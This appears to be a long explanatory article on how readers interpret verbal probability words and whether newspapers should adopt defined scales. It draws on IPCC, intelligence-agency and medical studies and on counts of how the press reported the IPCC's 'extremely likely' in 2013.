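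This result is a problem for fixed meanings. A fixed scale stops writers from exaggerating, because a 10% chance of a hurricane and a 10% chance of a snow flurry must get the same word. But readers will still discount warnings as if they were exaggerated, so they will underestimate the events that matter most. Patt and Schrag made this criticism of the IPCC's scale, and it would also apply to a newspaper's.

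The experiment had only about 38 students for each version, and some of them may have thought that a hurricane in Boston was rarer than September snow, in which case the base rate explains part of the result. The direction of the exaggeration also depends on who is speaking. Doctors often soften bad news, and may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. According to research that Teigen reviews, patients often see through this, but not always. A reporter who quotes both a forecaster and a surgeon may therefore be passing on words that misstate the risk in opposite directions.

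### "Likely to pass" and "unlikely to fail"

Readers give "likely" and "unlikely" values that add up to less than 100%, although the two words are mirror images on most official scales. In the Dutch survey, the average answer was 75% for "likely" and 16% for "unlikely", a total of 91%. In a 1967 study by Lichtenstein and Newman, the averages for the English words were 72% and 18%. Individuals' answers show the same gap, so it doesn't come merely from averaging different people. The averages for "very likely" and "very unlikely" come closer to 100%, adding up to about 95% in both studies.

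A headline writer who turns "The bill is likely to pass" into "The bill is unlikely to fail" changes the message, even where the scale allows the swap. If readers match the Dutch averages, they will take the first headline to mean a 75% chance of passing and the second to mean 84%.

The larger problem is how improbable "unlikely" sounds to readers. An average of 16% or 18% is below the entire American band for the word (20–45%) and the entire British one (25–35%). An American analyst may correctly call a 40% chance "unlikely", and many readers will imagine a chance less than half that size. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research by Teigen and others which suggests that readers may take the word to mean something even less probable. People most often applied "unlikely" and "improbable" to outcomes that had never occurred. An "improbable"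 exam grade, for instance, was one that no student had received, rather than one that a few had.

Language models show a weaker form of this asymmetry. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models on eleven expressions and found that the averages for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96%, compared with 85% in an older synthesis of human studies. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do and varied most over "possible", but they generally gave higher numbers than people. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) likewise reports that "likely" means about 80% when a chatbot uses it and about 65% to a human reader. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models often attach much less uncertainty to "possible" than people do.

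### Which outcome the phrase points to

Two phrases can convey similar probabilities but leave readers with opposite impressions. "There is a chance that the treatment will work" makes readers think of success, while "It is uncertain whether the treatment will work" makes them think of failure. The Norwegian psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen, who has studied this property since the 1980s, calls it directionality.

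In the lecture *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen (2025) describes an experiment about two economic forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and the other said it was "not quite certain." Two-thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind, since "not quite certain" suggests something like 70%. Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20, and two-thirds of them said the first forecaster had been more right.

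So people gave more credit to the forecaster who seemed to have thought the event less probable, because "possible" emphasized the chance that it would happen. A columnist who writes that a recession is "possible" can expect the same credit if one arrives, and won't have been wrong if none does.

Teigen and a colleague, Wibecke Brun, tested which way a phrase points by asking people to complete sentences. After "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because…", they gave reasons for a rise, such as greater demand. After "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because…", they gave reasons against one, such as new oil fields. People who disagree about the number a phrase stands for hardly disagree about its direction, and they all take "possible" as positive and "uncertain" as negative.

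A phrase's direction can change decisions. In another of the experiments, people favoured a treatment that had "some possibility" of helping and rejected one whose benefit was "somewhat uncertain". A health reporter who chooses between these phrases for style may sway readers for or against a treatment without meaning to.

The direction of a phrase also affects stories that quote several experts. If two advisers both call something "rather likely", some listeners conclude that it is "quite likely", as though the second opinion were new evidence. If both say "rather unlikely", some conclude that it is even less likely. Teigen (2022) found in *Combining verbal forecasts* that the direction of the phrase, not the size of the probability, determines whether listeners raise or lower their estimate. Listeners are sometimes right to adjust, because two experts with separate evidence should convince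 us more than one. But experts who have read the same opinion poll add little to each other, and news stories seldom make clear whether the experts' evidence is separate.

Directionality better explains the problem that Kent left in his footnote, where a grave event with a 30% chance is described as "probably not". The number behind the phrase may be accurate, but the phrase draws readers' attention to the event not happening. In recent experiments, which Teigen summarises, Marie Juanchich and colleagues found that people tend to disregard improbable climate outcomes when scientists call them "unlikely", the word the IPCC recommends. The researchers suggest writing "a low probability" instead, which is positive in direction and still conveys that the chance is small.

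Britain's "realistic possibility" has the same advantage, but it is the phrase whose probability people understand least. "A 30% chance" would point in the same direction and make the number clear.

### May, might, could and possible

Headlines depend on "may", "might" and "could", which the official scales leave out. These words are short and fit any story, and events can hardly ever prove them wrong.

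According to Ponce, "may happen", "might happen" and "could happen" all had a median answer of 40% in Kucharski's data, though the answers varied widely. A sub-editor who changes "may" to "might" to sound more cautious is therefore making a distinction that readers, on the whole, don't perceive.

A median of 40% is also very high for words that commit the writer to so little. "The volcano could erupt this year" is true even if the chance is one in a thousand, in which case a reader who takes "could" to mean 40% overestimates the risk by a factor of 400. Readers know that most volcanoes stay quiet, and the base-rate experiments suggest that this knowledge will lower their estimate. They know less about an unfamiliar subject, such as a new virus or an obscure clause in a trade treaty, so they have to rely more on the word itself.

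"Possible" is even less clear because it has two meanings. Mosteller and Youtz, who surveyed science writers, found that some people took it literally, as anything that is not impossible, while others thought of rare events, as in "barely possible". In the Dutch survey, answers for the equivalent word ranged from 20% to 70%, with a peak around 50%. Participants may have picked 50% because they thought the word meant about an even chance, or because they had no idea and the middle of the slider seemed safe. People agree more about "impossible", which they put close to 0%.

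People use these words in yet another way when a quantity follows them. Teigen asked students about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. About 80% completed the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win…" with $1,000. When he then gave them "In this lottery, it is almost impossible to win…", they wrote $1,000 again.

Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova, in *Verbal Probabilities*, found the same pattern with laptop batteries that had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours in a test. People used "certain" for durations near the bottom of the range and "possible" for durations near the top, which few of the batteries had reached. In these experiments, people used "can" in the same way as "possible".

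When a newspaper writes that house prices "could fall by 30%", the figure is probably the worst case in somebody's forecast. Readers who know this convention will understand the figure as a limit, but others may think a fall that large has a fair chance of happening, perhaps the 40% that people give to "could happen" on its own. The writer can avoid the confusion by printing the central estimate beside the extreme one. Teigen notes that even the IPCC's reports repeatedly use "can" and "could" for expectations that their scale does not define.

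"Likely" also changes its meaning before a quantity. In an experiment on the cost of a planned highway, people used it to mean typical. They saw a chart with the probability of each possible cost, and 79% said that a cost in the middle band, from 100 to 110 million, was "likely", although that band had a 16% chance of containing the true figure. Few said the same of the costs at either end of the chart, although each end also had a 16% chance.

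All the official bands for "likely" start at 55% or higher, so a newspaper that adopted one could not call a cost of 100 to 110 million "likely", even if that sounds natural. It could use the word for a statement that will prove either true or false, such as "the road is likely to cost more than 100 million". If the chart is symmetrical, that statement has a 58% chance of being true, which is enough for "likely" on the American and British scales.

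## Does printing the definition help readers?

The 2004 experiment in which patients overestimated a "common" side effect included 120 people taking a cholesterol drug after heart surgery or a heart attack. They attended rehabilitation clinics at two hospitals in Leeds. Each read a statement about one side effect, either constipation or pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Half read the official word for how often it occurs, and half read a percentage.

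| Side effect | What patients read | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Constipation | "common" (officially 1–10%) | 34.2% |
| Constipation | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis | "rare" (officially 0.01–0.1%) | 18% |
| Pancreatitis | 0.04% | 2.1% |

Patients who read "rare" thought that nearly one person in five would get pancreatitis, which is 180 times the official maximum. Patients who read 0.04% gave much lower estimates, but their average of 2.1% was still about fifty times too high. A few very high answers can raise an average like this, so the typical patient may have done better. Patients who read the words also had a worse opinion of the medicine than those who read percentages, and the researchers feared that some people would make the wrong decision about taking it.

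The regulators had defined their words, but these patients could not see the definitions. A newspaper that defined "likely" on a page about its editorial standards would leave most of its readers in the same position. It could instead make a table of definitions easy to find from every article, or use the bracketed format, which gives the number or band each time the word appears, as in "likely (55–80%)". Psychologists have compared these two methods several times.

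### Climate sentences

Much of this work comes from the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues, who tested the IPCC's scale. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. All but one used "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". After each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to give the probability they thought its authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values those authors could have meant.

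One group saw only the words. A second group also saw the IPCC's table and could reopen it at any time by clicking a button. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence. One of these groups saw the IPCC's own range, and the other saw a narrower range within it, 5 or 10 percentage points wide.

People's best estimates fell inside the official bands 47% of the time when the sentences had no numbers and 59% of the time when they did. The table alone helped only a little. On a stricter test, which required a person's whole range of estimates to fall inside the band, 6% of answers passed with words alone and 13.5% with the table.

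When the sentence included no numbers, readers' median answer was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", although the IPCC defines the first as under 33% and the second as under 10%. Printing the numbers helped readers distinguish the two words, and the medians fell to 24% and 17%. The median for "very unlikely" was still above the 10% limit printed in the sentence.

The sentences themselves were partly to blame for the wrong answers. To get enough examples of "unlikely", the researchers had reworded some of the IPCC's findings. One became "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming", which a competent sub-editor would have rewritten. Anyone who loses track of the negatives will answer on the wrong side of 50% and seem to have misunderstood "unlikely".

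The next two studies used broader samples. The 2012 one surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Its results appear in Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*. The share of best estimates that fell inside the IPCC's bands was 21% with words alone, 19% with a table available and 30% with brackets, so the table did not help. The average answers were 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", so Americans seem to have taken both words to mean "about even".

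The 2014 study collected almost 11,000 usable responses across 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised it for an IPCC meeting. Half the participants could follow a link to the table, and half saw the band beside the word. The figures below are the percentages of best estimates that fell inside the official band.

| Word | IPCC band | Link to the table | Brackets |
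|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |
| Average | | 27% | 40% |

Printing the definition in brackets roughly doubled the score for the two extreme words but did much less for the two milder ones. It also brought the words' meanings in different languages closer together, which would interest a news agency that translates its copy. The link to the table failed because people opened it only about one time in eight.

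Even though the band was printed in the sentence, 60% of answers fell outside it. Wintle and colleagues suggest that the IPCC's nested bands confused people, because it is hard to tell whether "likely" stops where "very likely" begins. That can't be the main reason, because a reader who wrongly took "likely" to mean 66–90% would have given an answer in that range, and the researchers would have counted it as correct.

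Two other explanations are more convincing. People's answers varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change, so some of them may have given their own opinion of the claim instead of the authors'. The way the IPCC writes its bands may also matter. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment by Harris and others in which people's answers were closer to 50% when they read "greater than 66%" than when they read "66–100%". A newspaper that prints the band in brackets should give both ends.

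### Four ways to show a band

Wintle and colleagues repeated the comparison with the American intelligence scale, whose bands don't overlap. Their 924 participants had signed up to hear about a larger research project, and just over half lived in Australia. Everybody read the same eight sentences from American intelligence reports, one of which said that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. The sentences used each of the four terms from the climate studies twice.

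The researchers randomly assigned people to four formats. One group saw the words alone. Another could click a link to the full table. A third saw the band in a pop-up box when they moved the mouse over the word, and the fourth saw it in brackets.

The main measure was the overlap between a person's range and the official band, calculated as the part the two ranges share divided by the total they cover together. If somebody thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official band is 5–20%, the ranges share the 10 points from 5% to 15% and together cover the 19 points from 1% to 20%, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

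| Format | Participants | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 236 | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 231 | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up box | 225 | 40% | 65% |
| Brackets | 232 | 66% | 82% |

Brackets doubled the overlap, while the link and the pop-up barely improved it. Only 47% of the people with the link clicked on it, and those who did looked up about two of the eight sentences. In the pop-up group, 46% said they had used the box, on average for four or five sentences. Instructions had pointed out the pop-up to them, which wouldn't happen on a news site. The researchers added those instructions because only four of twelve people in a pilot had noticed the pop-up.

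Among people who used these features, the overlap was 44% with the link and 49% with the pop-up, which is better but still far below 66%. These people chose to look, so they may have been more careful readers than the rest.

People had the most trouble with "unlikely", and they disagreed more about the two negative words than about the two positive ones. Those who scored better on a short test of numerical skill kept closer to the official bands, while older people strayed from them slightly more. Education made no detectable difference. Political views had no detectable effect on people's best estimates, perhaps because forecasts about Afghanistan provoke Australians less than forecasts about the climate provoke Americans.

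The overlap measure wrongly penalises readers whose range is narrower than the official band, even when it lies entirely inside it. Somebody who takes "even chance" to mean 45–55%, when the official band is 40–60%, scores only 50%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, recalculated the results using the share of each person's range that lies inside the band. Scores rose in every format, and brackets still scored highest.

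### Words, numbers or both

None of these experiments included a group that saw numbers without words, so they could not show whether the word in "likely (60–90%)" adds anything. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) included such a group in an experiment with 1,202 adults in the United States and Canada, using NATO's five-word scale. Each person first saw the scale, then read a forecast from an imaginary intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. In the forecast, half of them were "likely" or "unlikely" to survive or, in some versions, to die. The forecast gave the word alone, the word with its band, or the band alone. The table shows the results for the 902 people who had seen the full scale.

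| Format | Best estimates inside the band | Average distance from the middle of the band | Answers of exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 40% | 21 points | 23% |
| Word and band | 69% | 14 points | 5.5% |
| Band | 69% | 15 points | 2.6% |

The people who got only a word had read NATO's table of definitions moments earlier, and could open it again before they answered. Yet their median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%. Those who reopened the table did better than those who didn't, but worse than people who had the numbers in front of them.

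Mandel and Irwin also tested whether the numbers in the table mattered. Some people in the word-only group saw a version that listed NATO's five words in order without the percentages. Their best estimates were not significantly worse, although their ranges matched the bands slightly less well. A table printed on page two of a newspaper might therefore do little more than remind readers that "highly likely" is stronger than "likely".

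Some of the many 50% answers may have meant "I don't know", which people often express as "fifty-fifty". Of the people who saw only a word, 11% gave roughly 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimate. Mandel and Irwin think that such people may be unable to turn a probability word into a number at all. The test sentence may also have prompted answers of 50%, because it was about the chance that *half* of the civilians would survive, and a hurried reader could easily have answered with the half. The other groups read about the same half, so this doesn't explain why numbers helped, but it may have made the gain look larger than it would be for an ordinary sentence. When Mandel and Irwin removed everybody who had answered between 49% and 51%, people who saw only a word still did worst.

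On every measure, readers were about as accurate with the word and band together as with the band alone.

In medicine, printing the definition seems to do harm. Official guidance in Britain recommends that drug leaflets give the word and the number together, as Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2009) explain in *Communicating the Risk of Side Effects to Patients*. In a 2016 experiment that Mandel and Irwin describe, some people read the word with a number, as in "common (up to 1 in 10)", and others read only the number. Both groups overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment, but those who also saw the word overestimated them far more.

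The most likely reason for the difference is that NATO's "likely" means roughly what people already think it means, while the regulators' "common" does not. Printing both the word and the number does no harm when they agree, but when they conflict, the word pulls the reader's estimate away from the number. If that is right, a newspaper can't define its words however it pleases and rely on the numbers in brackets to correct any misunderstanding.

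### How large is the gain?

Five of these experiments counted how many best estimates fell inside the official band, so their results can be put side by side.

| Experiment | Scale | No numbers in the sentence | Brackets | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University community, 2009 | IPCC | 47% | 59% | 12 |
| American public, 2012 | IPCC | 19–21% | 30% | 9–11 |
| 24 countries, 2014 | IPCC | 27% | 40% | 13 |
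| Wintle and colleagues, 2019 | American intelligence | 59–65% | 82% | 17–23 |
| Mandel and Irwin, 2021 | NATO | 40% | 69% | 29 |

Printing the definition in brackets worked best every time, across different scales, topics and kinds of people. The gains were larger with the intelligence scales than with the IPCC's. The intelligence scales have separate bands that are closer to ordinary usage, but the sentences and participants also differed, so the bands may not explain all of the extra gain.

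None of these people were reading the news. The 2012 American sample must have included many newspaper readers, but they read sentences about the climate. Only the Leeds patients read about something that affected them personally, and they read about medicines. The newest experiment dates from 2021.

A newspaper should probably expect a smaller gain than these studies found. The participants knew they would have to give a number, so they had a good reason to look at the one in brackets, and many may simply have copied it. Nobody has asked them what they remembered an hour later. People skimming a newspaper don't expect to be asked for a number, so they have less reason to look at the brackets. But they have even less reason to open a table, so brackets would very likely still work better than a table.

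### Fitting the bands to the readers

If readers resist a definition that conflicts with ordinary usage, the obvious remedy is to base the definition on ordinary usage. Ho and colleagues did this by asking people what numbers they attached to each word, then setting the boundary between neighbouring words at the number at which people switch from one to the other.

Suppose a newspaper asks 100 readers what percentage best fits "likely" and "very likely", to the nearest five percentage points. The answers below are invented.

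| Number | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who chose it for "likely" | 20 | 28 | 22 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Readers who chose it for "very likely" | 2 | 5 | 10 | 18 | 25 | 24 | 16 |

More readers think of "likely" than "very likely" at 75% (22 against 10), but at 80% more think of "very likely" (18 against 14). The newspaper should therefore call a 75% chance "likely" and an 80% chance "very likely".

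With that boundary, 30 of the answers for "likely" are too high for its band and 17 of the answers for "very likely" are too low, so 47 of the 200 answers are misplaced. If the newspaper followed EFSA and started "very likely" at 90%, it would misplace 8 answers for "likely" and 60 for "very likely", a total of 68. No boundary misplaces fewer than 47. Fitting therefore reduces misunderstanding, but in this example almost a quarter of the answers still fall in the wrong band, because readers disagree and no single boundary suits them all.

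This version of the method uses only people's best estimates. A second version also uses the lowest and highest values that each person would accept. It scores how well each probability fits the word, rising from 0 at the lowest value to 1 at the best estimate, then falling to 0 at the highest. For a reader who thinks "likely" runs from 60% to 90% and fits 70% best, the score for 80% is (90 − 80)/(90 − 70), or 0.5. The researchers average everyone's scores and again place the boundary where the lines for two neighbouring words cross.

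In the 2014 climate survey, about 350 Americans gave numbers for the four words without any context. Ho and colleagues applied both versions to those answers.

| Word | IPCC | Fitted to best estimates | Fitted to whole ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 65–100% | 75–100% |

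They then checked the new bands against the answers British and Australian participants had given for the IPCC's sentences. About 40% of those answers fell inside the first method's bands and 43% inside the second's, compared with roughly 26% for the IPCC's own bands. Part of the improvement comes from the new bands being wider. A band for "very likely" that starts at 75% includes more answers than one that starts at 90%, but it also gives the reader less information.

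No newspaper could use these bands as they stand, because they would allow a reporter to call something "likely" when it had a 45% chance and was therefore more likely not to happen. This happened because the survey had no word for an even chance, so "unlikely" and "likely" had to cover the middle of the scale. A newspaper would need to include "about even" in its own survey.

The bands also depend heavily on who is asked. The Dutch participants in the previous section put "likely" at 75% on average. On both fitted scales, that is at the start of "very likely" or well inside it. A newspaper that wanted to fit a scale would do best to ask its own readers.

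A second study, of intelligence analysts, gives less reason to fit the bands to how people use the words. Ho and colleagues derived two sets of bands from the answers of 34 Canadian analysts and tested them on 27 British ones. On the full list of words, 79% of the British answers fell inside the better set of fitted bands, compared with 53% inside the American bands and 56% inside those that British Defence Intelligence used at the time. But when the researchers dropped the two most extreme words, "remote chance" and "almost certain", and kept five others, the American bands scored 81% and the fitted ones 78% and 79%. With so few analysts, a difference of two or three points is not meaningful, so the American bands did as well as the fitted ones on those five words.

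Wintle and colleagues asked 809 people what all seven American terms meant, without giving any context, and fitted numerical bands to the answers. The bands were reasonably close to the official ones that analysts use. "Roughly even chance" matched almost perfectly, and "likely" and "unlikely" matched less well. People put "almost no chance" higher than the official band and "almost certainly" lower.

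Those last two mismatches are a reason not to base the scale only on readers' interpretations. People's average estimates for extreme words drift towards the middle, so such a scale would have no word for a 1% chance. Wintle and colleagues suggest that some words may have to be reserved for such cases, even if readers interpret them differently at first. They also warn that readers may struggle to distinguish more than seven words.

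A newspaper could therefore adopt the American bands with little change and avoid the cost of a survey. It would mainly need to reconsider "unlikely", which readers take to mean a smaller chance than the official 20–45%.

### The case against bands

David Mandel, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in a 2021 comment that such scales are unlikely to communicate uncertainty effectively, and that organisations should give numbers instead. Budescu had previously spent years recommending ways to repair the IPCC's scale.

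One difficulty is that probability words have no sharp boundaries. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes a probability word as conveying a range in which some values carry more weight than others. For most people, 70% is a very good example of "likely", 80% is a fair one and 90% is a poor one, with no point at which the word stops applying. A scale has to set such a point. On the American scale, a 79% chance is "likely", the same as a 56% chance, even though it is much closer to an 81% chance, which is "very likely".

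Mandel and Irwin point out that readers can mistake a definition in brackets for a forecast. In "The strike is likely (55–80%) to go ahead", the numbers define "likely" as the newspaper uses it in every article. But most readers would think that the reporter has looked into this strike and can't narrow the chance down any further. If the reporter's actual estimate is 78%, the brackets make the forecast vaguer and give a false impression of what the reporter knows.

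Mandel and Irwin also reject the usual justification for using words, which is that many people are bad with numbers. In their experiment, people who were worse with numbers also tended to keep less closely to NATO's bands. The correlations were weak, at around 0.2, but they don't support the idea that a banded scale helps less numerate readers. These readers have to remember a word, a range and the connection between the two.

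Most of this supports using numbers instead of words. It gives much less reason to prefer undefined words, which newspapers print now, to defined ones. Readers of an ordinary article also get the same "likely" for 56% and 79%, and perhaps for 95% if another reporter wrote it. Mandel and Irwin accept part of this, writing that where ease of writing matters most, a scale may be better than no scale because it can at least steer writers away from the vaguest expressions. They add that it will do the opposite if its designers choose a phrase like Britain's "realistic possibility".

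Printing the numbers in the sentence also makes the cutoffs between terms less of a problem. A reader who sees "likely (55–80%)" doesn't have to guess what range the word covers. The reporter must still choose a word for a chance of exactly 80%, but any form of rounding has borderline cases.

Budescu's 2016 proposals to the IPCC offer a good way to clear up the confusion over what the brackets mean. He recommended bands that follow ordinary usage and don't overlap, with numbers beside the word every time. He would also let authors narrow the standard band for a particular finding when their evidence allowed it. If "likely" normally meant 60–85%, they could write "likely (65–75%)". The numbers would then give the probability of the event, as readers assume they do, and the scale would only determine which word goes with them.

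The Illinois experiment suggests that readers would notice a narrower range. When Budescu and colleagues printed one beside "very likely", the gap between people's lowest and highest estimates shrank from 23 points to 11. A reporter who thought the strike had a 78% chance could write that it was "likely (75–80%)" to go ahead, and readers would learn more from this than from the full band. The reporter would need to have an estimate that precise and be willing to print it.

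## What have journalists done with such scales so far?

The statisticians Mosteller and Youtz (1990) argued in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* that the meanings of probability words were stable enough to write down as a code. They compared average answers from 20 studies of students, doctors, other medical workers and science journalists.

The survey *Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions* (2006) approached 637 American and Canadian members of the National Association of Science Writers, and 238 replied. According to its archive record, each writer put a percentage on 52 expressions, from "always" to "never". The writers also gave the lowest and highest figures they thought their readers would set for each expression, a guess that reporters usually make without noticing when they choose such a word.

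The case for a code was that the average meanings of most expressions varied only modestly across the 20 studies, even though the studies differed in their participants, instructions and way of asking the question. Other studies suggested that the meanings had stayed stable for 20 years and changed little in translation. If so, a code for journalists would only have to record what people already mean. Ho and colleagues note that most organisations instead set their official scales by decree.

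### What "very" does to a number

Mosteller and Youtz also found a simple rule for words like "very" and prefixes like "un-". Adding "very" halves a word's distance from the nearer end of the scale, 0 or 100. A negative prefix moves the word to the other side of the scale and also halves that distance. The table applies the rule to "likely", assuming it means 70%.

| Phrase | Calculation | Result |
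|---|---|---|
| Likely | starting point, 30 points below 100 | 70% |
| Very likely | half of 30 is 15, measured down from 100 | 85% |
| Unlikely | half of 30 is 15, measured up from 0 | 15% |
| Very unlikely | half of 15 | 7.5% |

The rule helps to explain why readers' values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to less than 100%. For most people, the prefix "un-" both reverses "likely" and makes it stronger. In the Dutch survey of phrases from a news website, "likely" averaged 75%. Reversal alone would put "unlikely" at 25%, while the rule predicts 12.5%. The actual average was 16%, which is closer to the rule's prediction. The rule also predicts that adding "very" to both words will halve the shortfall from 100%. In that survey the shortfall was 9 points without "very" and about 5 with it, close to the predicted 4.5.

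The American intelligence scale fits only half of the rule. Its band for "very likely" includes 85%, but its band for "unlikely" starts above 15%. A newspaper that followed ordinary usage would use "unlikely" only for chances of about one in six and would need another phrase for a 30% chance.

Even words that sound absolute did not average 0% or 100%. "Always" averaged 98% and "certain" 95%, while "impossible" and "never" each averaged 1%.

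"Possible" was the exception, because it meant different things to different people. If half of a paper's readers take it to mean 5% and the other half 50%, the average is 27.5%, which neither group has in mind. A code can't solve this by recording the average, so a newspaper would do best to keep the word out of its forecasts.

### The replies to Mosteller and Youtz

The journal printed comments for and against the proposal, followed by a rejoinder. The statistician Joseph Kadane suggested eleven terms to label the intervals. Kent had first tried the same number and found it too many. Herbert Clark, a psychologist who studies how people use language, also wrote a commentary.

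Stable averages are weaker evidence for a code than they seem. If half of readers think "likely" means 55% and the other half think 85%, the average will be 70% in every survey, but every reader will be 15 points away from it. The Dutch survey found that sort of spread. A newspaper needs each reader to understand what it means, so it should care more about the spread than the average.

Researchers disagree about how much context changes the meaning of these words. Mosteller and Youtz judged the effect to be mild, while Wallsten and Budescu thought it pervasive. According to *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, a standard scale can work only if people can set aside the meanings they normally attach to the words and the words keep the same meaning in every context.

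The base-rate experiment with American weather forecasters is relevant to the first condition. These forecasters use "chance" only for a 30–50% probability of rain, so they have more practice with a fixed meaning than almost anybody. But they took "chance" to mean 39% on average when it referred to a twisted ankle from a soccer game being sprained and not broken, and 18% when it referred to life-threatening effects from a flu shot. Wallsten and Budescu concluded that meanings "cannot be legislated".

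That claims more than the experiment shows. The forecasters had no reason to think that a doctor would follow the weather service's definitions, so they sensibly relied on what they knew about ankles and vaccines. The result doesn't show that anyone misreads "chance" in a weather forecast. But it is a problem for a general newspaper, whose scale would have to cover ankles, vaccines and rain alike. Readers who learned the meaning of "likely" from the politics pages might not apply it to the health pages.

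Mosteller and Youtz planned next to offer people actual codes and see how satisfactory they found them. No newsroom seems to have taken up the idea. Since then, most of the evidence on journalists and verbal scales has been about how they handle scales that other people wrote.

### "Extremely likely" in 1,906 articles

The IPCC's report of September 2013 gave newspapers a ready-made scale. The main text of the press release began with the finding that human influence was "extremely likely" to have been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century, which on the IPCC's scale means a probability of at least 95%. The press release explained its terms only in the last paragraph.

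In *How certain is 'certain'?*, Collins and Nerlich searched a news database for English-language items that mentioned the IPCC in the fortnight around the report's release. They found 1,906, of which 923 used a word such as "likely", "certain" or "confidence" about the report. They read these 923 closely to see whether a reader could tell that the words belonged to a scale.

| What the item did | All items | Without duplicates |
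|---|---|---|
| Implied that there was a scale | 225 | 141 |
| Explained that the words had set meanings | 47 | 30 |
| Total | 272 | 171 |

About 14% of the 1,906 items gave some sign of the scale. It is a little unfair to judge the press by that figure, because more than half of the items did not discuss how certain the findings were. Among the 923 that did, the share was 29%.

Most explanations were a single line giving the percentage for "extremely likely" or "very likely". Only two items, a CNN broadcast transcript and a piece from a specialist climate site, included a scientist explaining that the IPCC had calibrated its language.

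Most of the 225 items that merely implied a scale reported a change, for instance that scientists' certainty was "up from 90% in 2007". But 85 of them, or 9% of all 923 items, put the phrase and its number side by side, as in "extremely likely (95-100% probability)". This bracketed format worked better than every kind of separate table in the experiments with readers. Collins and Nerlich did not count it as an explanation, but it probably helped readers more than a sentence about the IPCC's lexicon would have. So a small minority of journalists had found the best format without any house rule.

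### The quotation marks

"Extremely likely" appeared 449 times in the 923 items. Journalists put it in quotation marks 374 times (83%) and attributed it to the report, the IPCC or scientists in general another 59 times. In the remaining 16 cases, they used the phrase without quotation marks or attribution.

Quotation marks are useful because they preserve the exact term. A reporter who changed "extremely likely" to "highly probable" for variety would lose the link to the scale. But the marks show only that someone else chose the words, not that the words have a definition, and some readers may think the newspaper doubts the claim.

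Journalists readily printed the 95% figure. "95% certain" appeared 178 times and "95% certainty" 147 times, and many other journalists wrote that scientists were 95% "sure". The figure then caused two new misunderstandings.

The IPCC gave 95% as a minimum, while "95% certain" presents it as the estimate. The difference is small here, but it would be much larger for the IPCC's "likely", which means 66% to 100% and would be reported as "66%".

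Readers also mistook the probability for a count of scientists. A letter to *The Telegraph* asked whether the IPCC meant that 19 of every 20 of its scientists agreed. A reader of the *Hobart Mercury* compared the finding to a case in which 95% of surgeons recommended an operation. Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, joked that about 5% of people think Elvis is still alive. All three treated a 95% chance that a statement is true as if it meant that 95% of people agreed with it. A newspaper that printed "likely (55–80%)" could expect similar letters, so adding a word to the brackets, as in "likely (a 55–80% chance)", would be safer.

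Forty-two of the items compared the finding with something familiar instead of explaining the scale, and half of these chose the harm done by cigarettes. An Associated Press story three days before the report collected several such comparisons. Scientists told the agency they were about as sure of man-made warming as they were that cigarettes kill. The story also cited risk experts, who pointed out that most people would not board a plane with only a 95% certainty of landing safely. Readers could conclude from the cigarettes that 95% is practically proof and from the plane that it is nowhere near enough, so these comparisons, though vivid, cannot replace the definition.

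### Other counts of climate coverage

The press had done no better with earlier reports. Painter's *Climate change in the media* (2013) examined about 350 articles from three newspapers in each of six countries: Australia, France, India, Norway, Britain and the United States. Of these, 177 covered IPCC reports. Collins and Nerlich note that 44% of the 177 used the IPCC's ideas of likelihood and confidence, but only 27 (15%) explained them. In Britain, 13 of 29 articles used them and two explained them.

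Collins and Nerlich compare their 14% with Painter's 15%, but the figures measure different things. Painter counted explanations, and the comparable figure in the later study is 5% (47 of 923 items had an explicit explanation). Painter's figure may be higher because the later study used a database search, which also picks up letters, news summaries and short agency reports that have less room for explanation.

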